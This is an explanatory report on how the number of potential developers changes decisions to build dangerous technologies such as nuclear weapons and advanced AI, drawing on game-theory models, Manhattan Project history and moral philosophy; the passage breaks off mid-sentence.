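# One builder or many: how the number of developers changes the decision to build a dangerous technology

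## The decision facing one builder and the decision facing many

Some technologies can harm people far beyond those who develop them. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are long-standing examples, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current one. Anyone considering developing such a technology has to judge how dangerous it is and who else could develop it. The number of other potential developers can reverse the decision even if the danger stays the same.

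In this report, a builder is any company, state, laboratory or team that is able to develop the technology and free to decide whether to. A lone builder has no rivals and no prospect of any. To abstain is to decide not to develop the technology, or not to take it further. A lone builder that finds the danger too great may abstain. If there are instead a thousand builders, each with the same values and the same beliefs about the danger as the lone builder, all thousand may go ahead, even if none is greedier or more careless. This is because the lone builder expects that nobody will build the technology if it abstains, while each of the thousand expects that one of the other 999 will.

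In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If a thousand builders all go ahead, and each would lose by stopping alone, then going ahead is an equilibrium, even if every builder would prefer that all had abstained.

Two standard games show how builders can end up there. The table shows how one of two builders ranks the possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The rival builder has the same preferences.

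| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| The builder goes ahead, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| The builder holds back, the rival goes ahead | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each builder does better by building whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and score 2, though both would have scored 3 by holding back. In an assurance game the top two scores are swapped, so holding back together scores 4 and building alone scores 3. Each builder now prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to, and to build if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each builder expects of the other. To hold back, builders in an assurance game mainly need good reason to believe each other, while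 those in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the scores, such as a penalty.

The remaining term, externality, means a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party deciding. In the textbook case, a factory's smoke settles on the next town, and the factory's owner has no financial reason to count that harm.

### A lone builder's sum

Suppose that building earns the builder a benefit of b = 1 but carries a probability p = 0.1 of a shared catastrophe, one that harms every builder regardless of who caused it. Each builder would then lose D = 100. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of b to D affects the decision. A lone builder's expected loss is pD = 0.1 × 100 = 10, which exceeds the benefit of 1, so it abstains. It would build only if it thought the probability of catastrophe was below b/D, or 1 in 100.

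This builder abstains out of self-interest, because the disaster would land on it, and its reason to abstain weakens as soon as some of the harm falls on others. If the total harm is still 100 and the builder bears a share s of it, the builder compares b with spD. With s = 0.05, it weighs a benefit of 1 against an expected harm to itself of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and builds. It would do the same at any share below 10%. The total expected harm is still 10, so in expectation the builder gains 0.5 while the world as a whole loses 9. This externality arises even though the builder has no rivals.

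Companies are the clearest example, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. A firm worth 5 that risks doing damage of 100 in effect bears a 5% share of the harm. Making the firm liable for all the damage does not fully solve this, because no court can collect 100 from a firm that has 5. A disaster that kills everyone would kill owners and ministers too, so self-interest alone may be enough to restrain them, though a builder that counts only its own death may still accept a higher risk than the rest of the world would. Outsiders can also benefit. If the technology brought other people gains worth 15, a lone builder that counted only its own benefit, b = 1, would abstain even though, on these numbers, the total benefits would justify the risk.

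The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the more comforting result that a single developer would choose a safer level of development than competing developers do. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger but also raise the chance of a disaster for everyone. Strength matters only for winning the contest against other developers, so a developer with no rivals has no reason to go past the level it knows to be safe. Much of this result comes from the model's assumptions. The prize is the same however weak the winner's technology is, whereas in most markets even a monopolist earns more from a more capable product. Every participant also suffers the disaster in full, so the model excludes the builder with a 5% share.

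### The Manhattan Project as a test

The historical case that writers on this subject cite most often is the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists considered the possibility of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including their own side. They also believed they were racing a rival, but later it turned out that they had none.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, the physicist Arthur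 Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations at Los Alamos with the same result. Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* puts the visit to Compton in July 1943, a year later than Bethe did. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024) says that Compton reassured Oppenheimer, but Bethe remembered that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

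Two statements attributed to Compton about this episode conflict. In one, he says it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. Polborn takes the line from Compton's 1956 memoir, and Horgan quotes almost the same words from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. The other statement allows some risk. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

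The first statement is reasonably secure, but the figure is not. The figure rests on Buck's magazine article, which appeared some sixteen years after the event, and later writers do not repeat it consistently; Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The physicist Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced it. Konopinski's analysis argues that the reaction would not spread, and it contains no probability from which the figure could be derived. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent still thinks Compton probably did say it because, as far as Kent knew,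 Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with the human race.

The figure is therefore useful only as a report of the risk Compton would tolerate, not as a measurement of the danger. That tolerance is strict. A builder that stops when the chance of catastrophe reaches three in a million treats the catastrophe as roughly 330,000 times as bad as success is good, whereas the builder in the example above uses a ratio of 100.

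The danger was probably far smaller than any of these numbers. Bethe (1946) explained publicly, thirteen years before Buck's article, that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star reaches some 20 million, and the relevant reactions still take millions of years there. He concluded that bombs of the existing kind were safe "by enormous margins". Polborn objects that the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and points to an early hydrogen bomb that yielded 250% of its calculated power because the designers had misjudged one isotope of lithium. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate, but that seems too high for this case. Bethe's argument extended well-tested theory to lower energies than laboratories normally used, where surprises are least likely, and the stars served as a rough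 check. Still, Polborn is right that a very small calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation behind it.

A similar fear may have mattered in Germany. Polborn quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who wrote that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a fission reaction would stay under control and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the prospect. Speer's account, published in 1970, is weak evidence about why Germany did not build a bomb. At least on the Allied side, having a rival did not stop people from checking for a disaster that would have killed them too.

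### After the rival had gone

Fear of a German bomb started the work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, first saw in 1939 that fission might make a bomb. He feared that someone would build one, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur", as The Independent quotes him. He joined the work anyway because the Germans might succeed. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) describes his reasoning as deterrence; he thought only the threat of immediate retaliation could keep Hitler from using such a weapon. A rival thus made restraint look useless and also made having a bomb more valuable, because it could now deter the use of someone else's.

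According to the same article, the Germans had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942, but the Allies kept racing for more than two years. An account reproduced in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* says that Rotblat saw at Los Alamos how enormous an effort the bomb took and doubted that Germany could match it, but stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

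The work continued without a pause. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying, none of which depended on Germany having a bomb. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would prove right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought most scientists had no scruples about the project and were content to let others decide.

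The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, introducing *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. But the historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed him out, because a diplomatic quarrel over French scientists had made it convenient to remove anyone on their team who was not British. Rotblat's convictions were real on either account, but Brown's account makes his departure weaker evidence of what conscience alone would have led him to do. In a comment below Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, who had worked from the appointment book of General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, adds that Groves accepted around the start of December 1944 that there was no German bomb. According to Norris, Groves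 tried to keep the news from spreading so that the scientists would go on working.

The American case does not establish that lone builders gamble with catastrophe. By 1945 the physicists had dismissed the danger of ignition, so the American government was not facing anything like p = 0.1 of a disaster that would fall on itself. It also had a new rival in the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, a story that Wellerstein finds plausible if a little too perfect. By 1945 the project had also spent much of its roughly $2 billion total cost, and it employed more than 125,000 people over its life. The remaining harm would fall first on Japanese cities and later on a world with a nuclear arms race, which Niels Bohr was already predicting to Rotblat at Los Alamos. Because the builder's own share of that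 harm was small and distant, the calculation favours building even if nobody else can, as in the 5% case.

Kent gives a peacetime example, with no enemy to forestall. Around 2000, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States prepared to run a new particle collider, physicists examined the remote possibility that it would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to derive several upper limits on the risk. The weakest was 1 in 5,000, which the first version of their paper described as "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. They also had separate theoretical grounds for thinking the scenario impossible. Kent agrees that the true risk may well be zero, but objects to the standard used to judge it acceptable. A second team had presented a limit of 2 in 100 million as plainly safe,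 but with six billion people on Earth, that limit still allows an expected 120 deaths. Nobody had settled beforehand what risk was acceptable, and physicists and administrators judged it rather than representatives of the public who would bear it.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, tries to draw rules for AI developers from the bomb project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do roughly what people can.) Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be wrong, given its effects on others, on the ground that it is better for the world if you win than if a rival does. By this definition, an AI company is racing if its staff believe it would be better for everyone to develop AI more slowly but carry on anyway. Saunders wants anyone who is racing to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop,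 and to keep checking that the rival is real and close. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such conditions. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had helped to start the American effort, later said he "would have done nothing" had he known the Germans would fail. Written conditions would have helped Rotblat's colleagues notice that their reason for working on the bomb had gone, but would not have bound Groves, who had other reasons and controlled the information.

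### What a larger number can change

A builder is decisive if its own choice settles whether the harm occurs, given what the others do. A lone builder is decisive because nobody builds if it abstains, but one builder among a thousand may not be. The claim that restraint changes nothing is only about whether a builder is decisive, and does not address how carefully it should proceed if it does build. A lone builder can spend years bringing p below 1 in 100 and lose only time, whereas a builder with a rival close behind may lose the prize, meaning what it gains by being first or strongest compared with what it would have if the rival won.

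The number of developers also matters when none of them are competing. If a thousand well-meaning laboratories each estimate the danger for themselves, only one has to underestimate it badly for the harm to happen. Philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. An agreement to hold back also becomes harder to reach and enforce with more developers, because each one has to be found, persuaded and monitored.

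These effects can occur separately. A fourth competitor might leave the other three as careful as before but misread the danger or refuse to sign an agreement. No single remedy addresses all these effects. Better shared estimates of the risk would help laboratories that disagree about p, but would do little for two states that agree on p and distrust each other.

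## Does one builder's restraint prevent anything?

People who develop a dangerous technology often defend the decision by saying that someone else would otherwise do it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. If I abstain, someone else will build the technology.
2. The harm will then be just as likely, just as large and just as soon as if I had built it.
3. So my abstaining would prevent no harm.
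4. Building would benefit me, and the harm was my only reason not to build.
5. So I should build.

If someone else would build the technology anyway, the harm would then be exactly the same, and preventing harm is the only reason to abstain, then a builder has no reason to abstain. People mostly argue about the first assumption, but the second is often weaker. Even a rival that is certain to build may do so two years later, or more carefully. The third is a moral claim, and many philosophers reject it.

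To test the argument, a builder can estimate the total chance of catastrophe twice, once supposing that it builds and once supposing that it abstains. Multiplying the difference by D, the builder's loss in a catastrophe, gives the expected loss that abstaining would prevent. If that exceeds b, the benefit of building, the builder does better to abstain. With the earlier figures of b = 1 and D = 100, abstaining is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, by whatever route. The estimate depends on four questions:

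- Who else would build, and by when?
- What is the chance that none of them does?
- Would they take more care than this builder, or less?
- Would they act differently after seeing this builder abstain?

The answers need evidence. Saunders, for example, wants anyone who cites a race with China to follow the actual construction of Chinese data centres. A rival just behind the leader may have kept up by copying it, in which case the rival might not get much further if the leader stopped.

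### How the answer changes with the number of builders

Suppose all builders share one risk. The technology has a 10% chance of being catastrophic, and one builder's attempt is enough to show whether it is. The fear that an atomic explosion would ignite the air concerned a risk of this kind, because once one bomb had exploded without igniting the air, a second of the same design added no such danger.

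One of n builders is deciding whether to build, and each of the other n − 1 builds with probability q, independently of the rest. Abstaining prevents the technology from being built only if none of the others builds it, which has probability (1 − q)^(n−1). Abstaining therefore prevents an expected loss of (1 − q)^(n−1)pD, and the builder goes ahead when b is larger than that.

If q = 1%, each of the other builders is very likely to hold back. With two builders, abstaining prevents an expected loss of 9.9, far more than the benefit of 1. With 100 builders, it prevents 3.7. The prevented loss is just above 1 with 230 builders and just below 1 with 231, so the better choice changes from abstaining to building. With 1,000 builders, abstaining prevents an expected loss of 0.0004.

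This calculation treats the other builders' behaviour as fixed, but they face the same choice. If all the others abstain, a builder that goes ahead gains 1 but takes on an expected loss of 10, so it does better to abstain too. If all the others build, it faces the expected loss of 10 whatever it does, so it nets −9 by building and −10 by abstaining. "All abstain" and "all build" are therefore both equilibria for two or more builders. This makes the example an assurance game, and adding builders does not turn it into a prisoner's dilemma.

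The more builders there are, the more each must trust the others to abstain. For any number of builders, abstaining is worthwhile only if the chance that nobody else builds is above b/(pD), which is 10% here. The table shows how likely each of the others must be to abstain.

| Number of builders | Abstaining pays if each of the others builds with a chance below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 68% |
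| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% |

When there are two builders, each still has reason to hold back even if it strongly suspects the other will build, but when there are 1,000, a builder has reason to hold back only if each of the others is almost certain to do the same.

The table assumes that builders decide independently, but real builders read the same research and watch the same events. If the other 999 all make the same choice, with a 50% chance of building, the chance that none builds is 50%, and abstaining prevents an expected loss of 5. The thousand builders with identical values and beliefs might well behave like this, so the table probably understates how much abstaining would prevent in their case. But if one rival is certain to build, abstaining prevents nothing in this example, even if the other 998 are certain to abstain.

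### Four assumptions that matter

Each laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens adds its own chance of a leak. Suppose every build likewise carries a separate 10% chance of catastrophe. A builder that expects each of the others to have a 1% chance of building now abstains until there are 2,303 builders, compared with 231 when they all share a single risk. The argument from replacement still works if enough others are certain to build. After 22 builds, the chance of disaster is already about 90%, and one more adds an expected loss of slightly less than 1.

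The argument can fail when each build carries a smaller, separate risk, even if everyone else goes ahead. If each build has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 10,000, pD is still 10. If 999 others build, there is a 37% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. One more build then adds an expected loss of 3.7 for a gain of 1, so the last builder should abstain, and "all build" is no longer an equilibrium. Advanced AI probably lies between these cases. Systems trained in similar ways may share a flaw, but each company can also make its own mistakes in deploying them.

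Restraint may also delay the harm without preventing it. If the leading builder stops and the next needs two years to catch up, people get two more years of life and researchers get two more years to work on safety. By the rule above, the delay is worth the leader's sacrifice if that research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to below 9%. A two-week delay would rarely reduce the risk that much.

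A replacement may be less careful. If this builder would run a 10% risk and its replacement a 12% risk, building prevents an expected loss of 2 and also earns the benefit. If the replacement would run only an 8% risk, building adds an expected loss of 2 for a gain of 1. Building to keep out someone worse is therefore sound in principle, but only if it does keep them out. If both build, people may face both risks. Rivals can also each believe that they are the careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Saunders thinks some Western AI companies would be more responsible than others, but is unsure by how much and notes that the difference could change over time. Saunders suggests that any decision that puts other people at serious risk should have benefits perhaps ten times as large as its downsides, to allow for errors in the estimate.

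Finally, restraint may influence others. Suppose there are two builders and the rival is 95% likely to build. Abstaining then prevents an expected loss of only 0.5, which is less than the gain from building. But if the rival was building mainly out of fear and would be only 85% likely to build after seeing this builder abstain, abstaining would be better by 0.5. The rival has to see the restraint and believe it for this to work. Restraint can also make the rival more likely to build, if the rival sees a chance to win.

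### An employee who expects to be replaced

An engineer deciding whether to leave an AI company faces the same question on a smaller scale. The direct effect of leaving depends on how much more the engineer would contribute than a replacement. If the next applicant is nearly as good, the company loses little. The Manhattan Project continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. But a company that pays one researcher several times what it would offer the next applicant presumably expects that researcher to contribute much more.

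The replacement's caution matters as well as their skill. Saunders gives an example from OpenAI. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for measuring dangerous capabilities, did not rule out releasing systems in the most dangerous category. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release systems in the top two categories unless it could reduce the risk. Less worried employees might not have objected. Saunders later lost trust in the leadership and resigned, and reports that many or all of the others who spoke up have also left. Staying can therefore do some good, but only while managers listen. Saunders considers leaving the safest default for employees whose managers withhold information from them and ignore alternatives.

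A company can fill one vacancy from a list of applicants, but it could not quickly replace half of a specialised team. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites *Pacing the frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. Signing a statement is a much smaller step than refusing to work, but a group that large could not assume that refusing would change nothing.

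### Does a bigger catastrophe make builders hold back?

Two recent models of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) appear to disagree about this. The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players deciding when to deploy AGI. Whoever goes first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and its value V is then split, with a share S going to the player that came second. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

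- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first when the upper line is larger. The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". When S is below one half, the player goes first if V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). If I = 1, π = 0.9 and the winner takes everything (S = 0), a player deploys once the technology is worth more than about 1.1, whether D is 100 or a million. Players may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss.

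In the model, a player that doesn't deploy first comes second, so someone deploys either way and the cost of catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. The same thing happens in the "all build" equilibrium above, where the builder faces an expected loss of 10 whatever it does. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so its payoff for waiting is about zero. The cost of war then remains in the comparison, and a worse war makes striking less attractive. The cancellation therefore depends on neither player being decisive, meaning that waiting protects neither of them.

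It also requires the rival's system to be exactly as safe as one's own. Elsewhere in the model, safety improves with research time. Under Tan's formula, increasing that time by less than 5% would cut the chance of failure from 10% to 9%. The decision to go first leaves out this gain because it is based on comparing the two payoffs at the same moment.

When the players differ in safety, D matters again. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of going first includes an extra term, D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose a player rates its own system 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 88%, with D = 100 and I = 1. It would deploy even a worthless technology, because keeping the rival out avoids an expected loss of 2. Such a player has more reason to hurry as the potential catastrophe grows. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic,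 OpenAI and xAI. By contrast, a player that believes its rival is safer has more reason to wait as D grows.

The other model comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

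If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, because a country whose rival is already accelerating loses c whatever it does. The shared loss therefore cancels out of its decision, as it does in Tan's model.

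In Tan's model, a bigger catastrophe does not stop a player that expects its rival to deploy anyway, but in Abraham and colleagues' model it can stop players that still expect each other to hold back. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but the cancellation effect does not establish this. An agreement can change what each side expects of the other, and in an assurance game that may be enough for both to hold back. The RAND model is limited in a different way because it assumes that one country will develop AGI, so restraint in it means a more careful pace rather than abstaining.

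*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, does include the option that nobody builds. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so a greater fear of losing cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold. The post also notes that if the loser's system could cause a catastrophe too, a builder might prefer to hold back even when its rival goes ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*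 (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, similarly suggests that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

### Can building be wrong if it changes nothing?

If a builder answers all four questions honestly and finds that its restraint would make no difference, whether it may build is still a moral question. The philosopher Jonathan Glover raised this question in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take it. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it also excuses a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, because someone will always take those jobs.

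Glover doesn't think the familiar reply, "What if everyone did the same?", works. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a proper description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if the scientist refused. Asking what would happen if everyone in that situation acted the same way then gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone. Leaving out other people's reactions can be disastrous. For example, a country that did so might decide to disarm and be destroyed when no other country followed.

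Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Small acts can also feed what Glover calls spirals, for example when each person who abandons a currency makes others more likely to abandon it. But Glover admits that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, for instance when the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects. These replies rely on consequences that the scientist had overlooked, so they give no new reason to refuse to a builder that has already considered every consequence.

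Another of Glover's arguments concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces the English text. Glover concludes that when a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each accounts for a hundredth of it. He applies this only to harms that come by degrees. An election result is all-or-nothing, so a vote that doesn't affect it contributes nothing to it. A catastrophe that any one builder would set off is also all-or-nothing. Glover's principle therefore counts against adding one more leaky laboratory, but not against a builder whose choice adds no danger.

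In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows why dividing up responsibility can mislead even when the outcome is good. Four people on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each one's share is twenty lives, but the fifth has saved nobody and could have saved ten people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, dividing a catastrophe equally among a thousand builders does not measure the difference each one made.

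Parfit also criticises people who ignore very small chances of very large harms. A nuclear engineer should not dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, especially when many reactors run every day. Builders can apply this by counting everyone's losses as well as their own. In the shared-risk example, however, counting a harm 10,000 times as large only raises the number of builders at which a builder goes ahead from 231 to 1,147, because each added builder reduces the chance of being decisive by a constant proportion.

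In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) uses small chances of making a difference to defend consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases make no difference, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. With larger batches, each purchase would be less likely to trigger an order, but the order would be correspondingly larger. By contrast, when builders share one risk, adding builders makes each less likely to be decisive without making the catastrophe any larger.

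In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) rejects the argument even for ordinary purchases. Shops throw away unsold food and suppliers absorb small changes in demand, so one buyer's chance of affecting production may be much lower than the average suggests. Defenders reply that a complicated supply chain need not make the expected effect small enough to ignore. Kagan accepts, however, that a customer who could see that a purchase wouldn't trigger a new order would know that it made no difference. A builder whose rival has already released the same technology may likewise know that its own decision makes no difference.

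Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that some harms have no exact point at which one more act makes things worse, so there is no triggering act whose probability anyone could estimate. Her own solution, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference, as long as the result might still fail because too few people act. This gives a builder a reason to abstain while general restraint is still possible, but not once a rival is certain to build.

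Some moral objections to building apply even if one builder's restraint would prevent nothing. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Neither shooter changes the outcome, but both act wrongly because together they kill someone. The same reasoning applies to a thousand builders that all go ahead. Parfit limits the blame to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by acting differently. If one builder would go ahead regardless and another builds only because of the first, only the first is to blame, because its restraint would have stopped both. If each builds only because it expects the other to build, there is more than one smallest group, and Parfit accepts that such cases need a further rule.

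A builder may also refuse to take part. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who follow it avoid guilt themselves while others suffer the consequences. That objection is serious when a less careful builder would step in, but much weaker when the replacement would do exactly the same thing, because refusing then deprives only the builder of a benefit. The argument from fairness is less useful here. Glover sees nothing unfair in staying at home when one's vote isn't needed, because this makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, answers that unfairness can be wrong even when it burdens nobody. But a builder takes unfair advantage of others' restraint only if some of them are holding back.

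Parfit adds a duty that applies even to people who care only about results. Someone who makes the best choice available, given what others do, may still act wrongly if their group could have done better by acting together and they could have persuaded it to do so. So even a builder whose own restraint would prevent nothing has to ask whether it could bring the others to an agreement.

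## Do more rivals make each builder take more risk?

A builder that has decided to go ahead still has to choose how careful to be. It can test for longer, restrict what its system may do, or spend more on safety, but each of these usually slows it down or makes its system perform worse. Researchers who have modelled this choice disagree about how another rival affects it. In some models every newcomer makes the others less careful, but in one model two rivals are more dangerous than ten. A rival can even make a firm wait longer before releasing a product.

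In most of these models, cutting a corner improves a builder's chance of winning the prize but also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt the builder itself. A new rival can shrink the gain, the loss or both. Builders become more careful if the gain shrinks faster and less careful if the loss does.

### When only the winner can cause the disaster

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team's precautions lower its chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

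A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. One team then considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

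- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, because either AI would work with probability s and the team gains e if the working AI is its own. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. With e = μ = 1, it is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

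The gain from cutting a corner is the same for any number of teams n, but the expected loss falls as n grows, because a team with many rivals will probably not win, and its carelessness harms nobody if it loses. Reducing the hostility between teams, e, also reduces the danger. Halving e to 0.5 removes the risk completely for two teams and cuts it from 80% to 60% for five.

An enmity of 1 is extreme. For a builder that would lose 100 times as much in a disaster as it stands to gain from the prize, e is 0.01. If μ is still 1, such builders take full precautions until there are more than 100 of them. The risk reaches 50% with 200 builders and 90% with 1,000. In the model, competition erodes safety standards only when en is larger than μ, although Tan cites this work as arguing that it will inevitably force players to do so.

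Armstrong and colleagues also found a case in which extra teams make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Only weak teams choose less than full safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If all capabilities are public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of the second-place team. Extra teams then tend to narrow the leader's margin and raise the risk. The table shows the chance of disaster when e = 0.5 and μ = 6.

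| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 8.1% | 18.7% |

The exception holds only where ability matters a lot. With μ = 1, teams that know only their own capability run a 56% risk when there are two of them and 72% when there are five. In 2013, *Racing to the Precipice* suggested that AI researchers were close to the first row, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies whose regular product releases let everyone compare them are probably closer to the last row.

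### When any builder can cause it

In Polborn's model, even a losing builder can destroy everyone, so the loosest restraints that anyone chooses determine the chance of catastrophe. Being more careful than the loosest rival reduces a builder's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all builders choose the same level of restraint.

The prize, π, is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, so π = 0.1 means that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The parameter α sets how much looser restraints raise a builder's chance of winning. With α = 3, a builder whose restraints are twice as loose as its only rival's wins eight times out of nine. The prize can also be a benefit that builders divide, such as a market, and the same formula then gives each builder's share.

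Suppose N builders have the same restraints and one loosens its own by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. With α = 3, that is 0.75 points with two builders, 0.27 with ten and 0.003 with 1,000. The loss hardly changes, because a builder that dies in a catastrophe loses as much however many others die with it. Adding a rival here mainly reduces the gain from loosening restraints, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it reduces the loss.

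If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, setting the gain equal to the loss gives the chance of catastrophe:

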